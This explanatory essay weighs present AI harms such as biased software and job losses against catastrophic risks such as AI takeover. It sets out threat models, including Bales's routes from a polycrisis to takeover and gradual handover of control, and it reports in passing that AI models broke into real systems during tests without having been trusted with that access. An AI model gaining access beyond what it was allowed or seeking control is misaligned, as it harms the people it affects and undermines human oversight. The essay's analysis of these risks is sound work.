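People already miss out on jobs, loans and medical care because of biased software, while no AI takeover or AI-enabled coup has happened yet. Some researchers therefore rank bias as the most worrying risk and think that talk of extinction distracts from addressing it. Others rank takeover first because people might never be able to correct it.

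Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, illustrates the divide with a 2023 television interview of Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk. Hinton said that his concerns "are different" from those of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". Gebru had co-written a 2018 study showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In an editorial that year, the journal *Nature* took the opposite view to Hinton's, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people discuss risk in public).

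### The case for putting present harms first

Present harms have victims who can testify and sue for compensation. Researchers can also test remedies for these harms, and no remedy for AI takeover has a record like that of face-analysis audits. When auditors repeated an earlier study of face-analysis software, the companies it had criticised had sharply reduced their errors with darker-skinned women.

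In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. There is no record of past AI catastrophes and no precise model of them, so the estimates are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

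Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can reveal whether leaders will start one.

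The asteroid is an odd precedent for giving a risk less priority, since astronomers responded to the 2% by looking harder. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects to putting "speculative" risks in a separate category and giving them less attention. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI risks, but they oppose restricting people's freedom based on numbers that reasonable people can reject.

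Some critics also suspect the motives behind the warnings. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna titled a 2023 article "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that such critics argue talk of extinction diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies.

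Warning of catastrophe could benefit AI companies in two ways. A company that says its product might end civilisation is also telling investors how powerful the product is, and large companies can afford to comply with strict safety rules more easily than small ones. But this does little to explain the warnings of Hinton, who gave up his job at Google. Leading AI scientists also joined company heads in signing a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Because companies can have selfish reasons for saying something true, their motives are a reason to check the claim with people who don't profit from it rather than to reject it.

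*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy groups in rich countries for treating extinction as the most important risk while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and notes that Kenya had misinformation wars even before large language models. It also argues that the usual focus on immediate harms fails to capture what poorer countries face.

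### The case for preparing for catastrophes

The worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. Travellers accept a 1% chance that an airline will lose their luggage, but few would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The case for caution is even stronger when the harm would be permanent. If biased software rejects a job applicant, a court can compensate her and the developer can correct the software for later applicants. After human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, and people who had permanently lost control to AI couldn't act on what they learned.

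Preparation may also have to start before the danger is obvious. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) recalls a 2019 dinner where OpenAI discussed the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, went to argue that OpenAI was being too cautious. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to be dangerous. The people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

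Early action has drawbacks too. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The story is a better argument against bans than against preparation in general. Screening synthetic DNA orders, for example, would help against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI.

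### A break-even calculation

In terms of expected deaths, even a very unlikely catastrophe can outweigh a present harm. As an invented example, suppose that faulty software for prioritising hospital patients kills 1,000 people a year for ten years, and that a possible catastrophe would kill 80 million. The two are equal if

probability of the catastrophe over the decade = (1,000 × 10) / 80,000,000 = 0.0125%

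or one chance in 8,000. The experts on the LEAP panel gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 even if AI progress is slow, and theirs would kill at least ten times as many people. Anyone who accepts that forecast and ranks risks by expected deaths should put the catastrophe far ahead.

It is hard to know whether to accept such an estimate, because the wording of a question can change it nearly a millionfold, as the experiment with college graduates showed. In the hospital example, a 5% chance of the catastrophe would mean 4 million expected deaths, while a millionth of that chance would mean four expected deaths.

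This uncertainty doesn't automatically favour present harms. Someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be zero or 0.025% should use the average, 0.0125%, which is the break-even point. They could also spend the next dollar on finding out which figure is right, as the astronomers did.

The calculation also leaves out who dies. Suppose the hospital software kills only members of one minority, because it underestimates how ill they are, while everyone else gets treated sooner. Many people would say that the hospital is wronging these patients and must stop, whatever the chance of some other disaster. But fairness is also a reason to prevent a catastrophe, which would kill members of the same minority too, probably at a higher rate than other people if they were poor.

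Another omission is whether money would change either outcome. If $10 million prevented a fifth of the hospital software's fatal mistakes, it would save 2,000 lives over the decade. To do as much good, the same money would have to cut the probability of the catastrophe by a fifth, from 0.0125% to 0.01%. Hospital records would show whether the first project had worked, but nobody could observe the change in probability. A funder who wants proof of results will therefore tend to choose work on present harms, even if the other project would save more lives.

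A catastrophe that killed 80 million people would leave 99% of humanity alive. If it killed everyone, the break-even probability would fall to about one in 800,000, and much further if the calculation included the people who would otherwise have been born. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning tends to become absurd once someone treats the loss as infinite, because any probability above zero then outweighs every present harm.

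### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's potential to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

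The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. Stars mark changes that could be due to chance, after a correction for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | First result | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (first study) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12* |
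| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (second study) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (second study) | +0.11* |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but only one of the six did. That fall, of 0.42 points, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. The third study had no British participants, so British readers might still react differently. Whichever headlines they had read, people in that study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

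*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, rejects the claim that concern about future catastrophes distracts from present harms, saying it "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong. The experiments show that reading a few headlines doesn't make people care less about bias a few minutes later, which is strong evidence against one version of the claim. But critics also worry that governments and funders, who have limited time and money, will be distracted. A reader can rate two dangers equally high, while a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between the two.

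Institutions do sometimes have to choose which risks to cover. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, dropped bias from its 2026 edition. This doesn't show that bias received less money or attention overall, since other bodies may cover it, but a survey of newspaper readers can't detect this kind of decision.

People who fear a catastrophe may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise public concern more than warnings of extinction do, and a test on 1,063 people supported this. But a campaign about jobs may win support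 for protecting jobs and do nothing about AI takeover.

### When smaller harms add up

Some researchers refuse to choose between present harms and future catastrophes. Carlini places present harms and extinction on one spectrum, separated mainly by how capable the AI is. Large-scale phishing needs models little better than those of early 2025, mass unemployment needs considerably better ones, and extinction needs models that outperform people at almost everything. He asks people focused on either end to persuade everyone else that there is something to worry about before they argue with each other over how much to worry.

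Kasirzadeh argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. In a *decisive* risk, a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an *accumulative* risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch everyone. Criminals then use AI to attack power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people who no longer believe official information riot instead of cooperating. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack does so much damage only because the earlier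 harms have removed the stability and trust that would normally contain it.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how a local crisis can disrupt every country. The pandemic did show that shocks spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The scenario also depends on many things going wrong together. It is mainly useful for showing that bias, fraud and unemployment can affect how well a society copes with something worse.

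Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains this effect more precisely using the idea of a *polycrisis*, a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. In his threat model, AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms make one another much worse, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. Bales considers this plausible enough to investigate but does not claim that it is likely.

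The second claim depends on society's capacity to respond. Suppose a country can deal with ten serious emergencies a year. It could handle six cyberattacks or six failures of automated infrastructure, but if all twelve happened in the same year, it would be unable to deal with two of them. Bales adds that inequality can cause unrest, that disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong, and that rich people who can pay to avoid problems have less reason to fix them.

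Bales acknowledges that one harm could also reduce other risks, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, but he leaves such cases aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. His argument is therefore better at showing how a polycrisis could happen than how often harms would escalate rather than prompt a solution.

Bales sees three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe: extreme power concentration, a gradual handover of control to competing AI systems, and AI takeover. The routes are connected. If a few people hold most of the power and hand much of their work to AI, an AI system needs less ability to take over, because it starts with more power and faces a weaker society. Bales suggests focusing prevention on power concentration, which plays a part in all three routes.

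### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades and with people still in charge. They think companies will grant AI control over important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off and send it for redesign long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

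On this view, bias, job losses, inequality, power concentration and the decline of democracy become "far more important" than catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their position with Kasirzadeh's, but note that her scenario relies heavily on attackers, while they are worried about "the current path of capitalism". They also differ from her in thinking that such harms are unlikely to be existential, though still extremely serious.

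None of these authors ranks the five risks directly, but their arguments suggest where each risk would go.

| Risk | Kasirzadeh | Bales | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | High: weakens society and can trigger the collapse | High: weakens society's ability to respond | Serious, but ordinary defences should work |
| Power concentration | Makes economic instability worse | Probably first: contributes to every route | Near the top |
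| Societal bias | Contributes through unfair profiling and lost rights | Not on his list of harms | Near the top |
| Automated capitalism | Partly covered by job losses and unstable markets | High: close to the gradual handover of control | Near the top for job losses and inequality, but not as a loss of human control |
| AI takeover | High: deserves as much attention as accumulative risks | High: more likely after a polycrisis | Low: the most speculative risk |

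Narayanan and Kapoor rank bias high because it is a serious harm in itself, while Kasirzadeh thinks much of its importance comes from what it could lead to. Her position is therefore less of a compromise than it first appears, because someone who objects to unfair treatment for its own sake shouldn't need to show that it could end civilisation.

### The normal-technology view in 2026

The economic part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up fairly well. In their May 2026 article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed in a recent essay that AI was having slow effects on the labour market, citing average economic growth and American unemployment below 5%. The estimated 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs may be an early sign of something larger, but they are not a sudden collapse.

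Misuse fits the argument less well. A company has to reorganise its work before AI can replace its staff, but an attacker can use a new model the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In 2025 they wrote that better tools for finding software flaws tend to help defenders. By May 2026 they were warning that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. Since then, AI models have broken into AISI's hardened test network, and the NCSC has reported a marked rise in attacks that use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer stronger defences to restrictions on models, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones.

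Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising donations. These results don't refute the prediction because, as the two had pointed out, people often give to charity willingly. But they weaken their reasoning that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve.

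The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about gradual trust. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests, before anyone had decided to trust them with that access. Testing can filter out unsafe models only if a failed test harms nobody. But people noticed the break-ins and changed their procedures, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. A slow start is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor caution against changing one's mind because of a single product, and this applies to an impressive model in 2026 as much as to a disappointing one. Interest in their essay surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, a reaction that *A guide to understanding AI as normal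 technology* calls "strange".

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct unless or until there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, though he says he isn't very worried about that. Many people who fear a sudden takeover expect it to begin this way. The framework therefore can't show that takeover is unlikely without a separate argument that AI won't improve itself rapidly.

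The evidence on that question is mixed. In an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI can speed up research without being able to run it. If AI learns to run it too, even someone who accepts Narayanan's framework could rank takeover higher.
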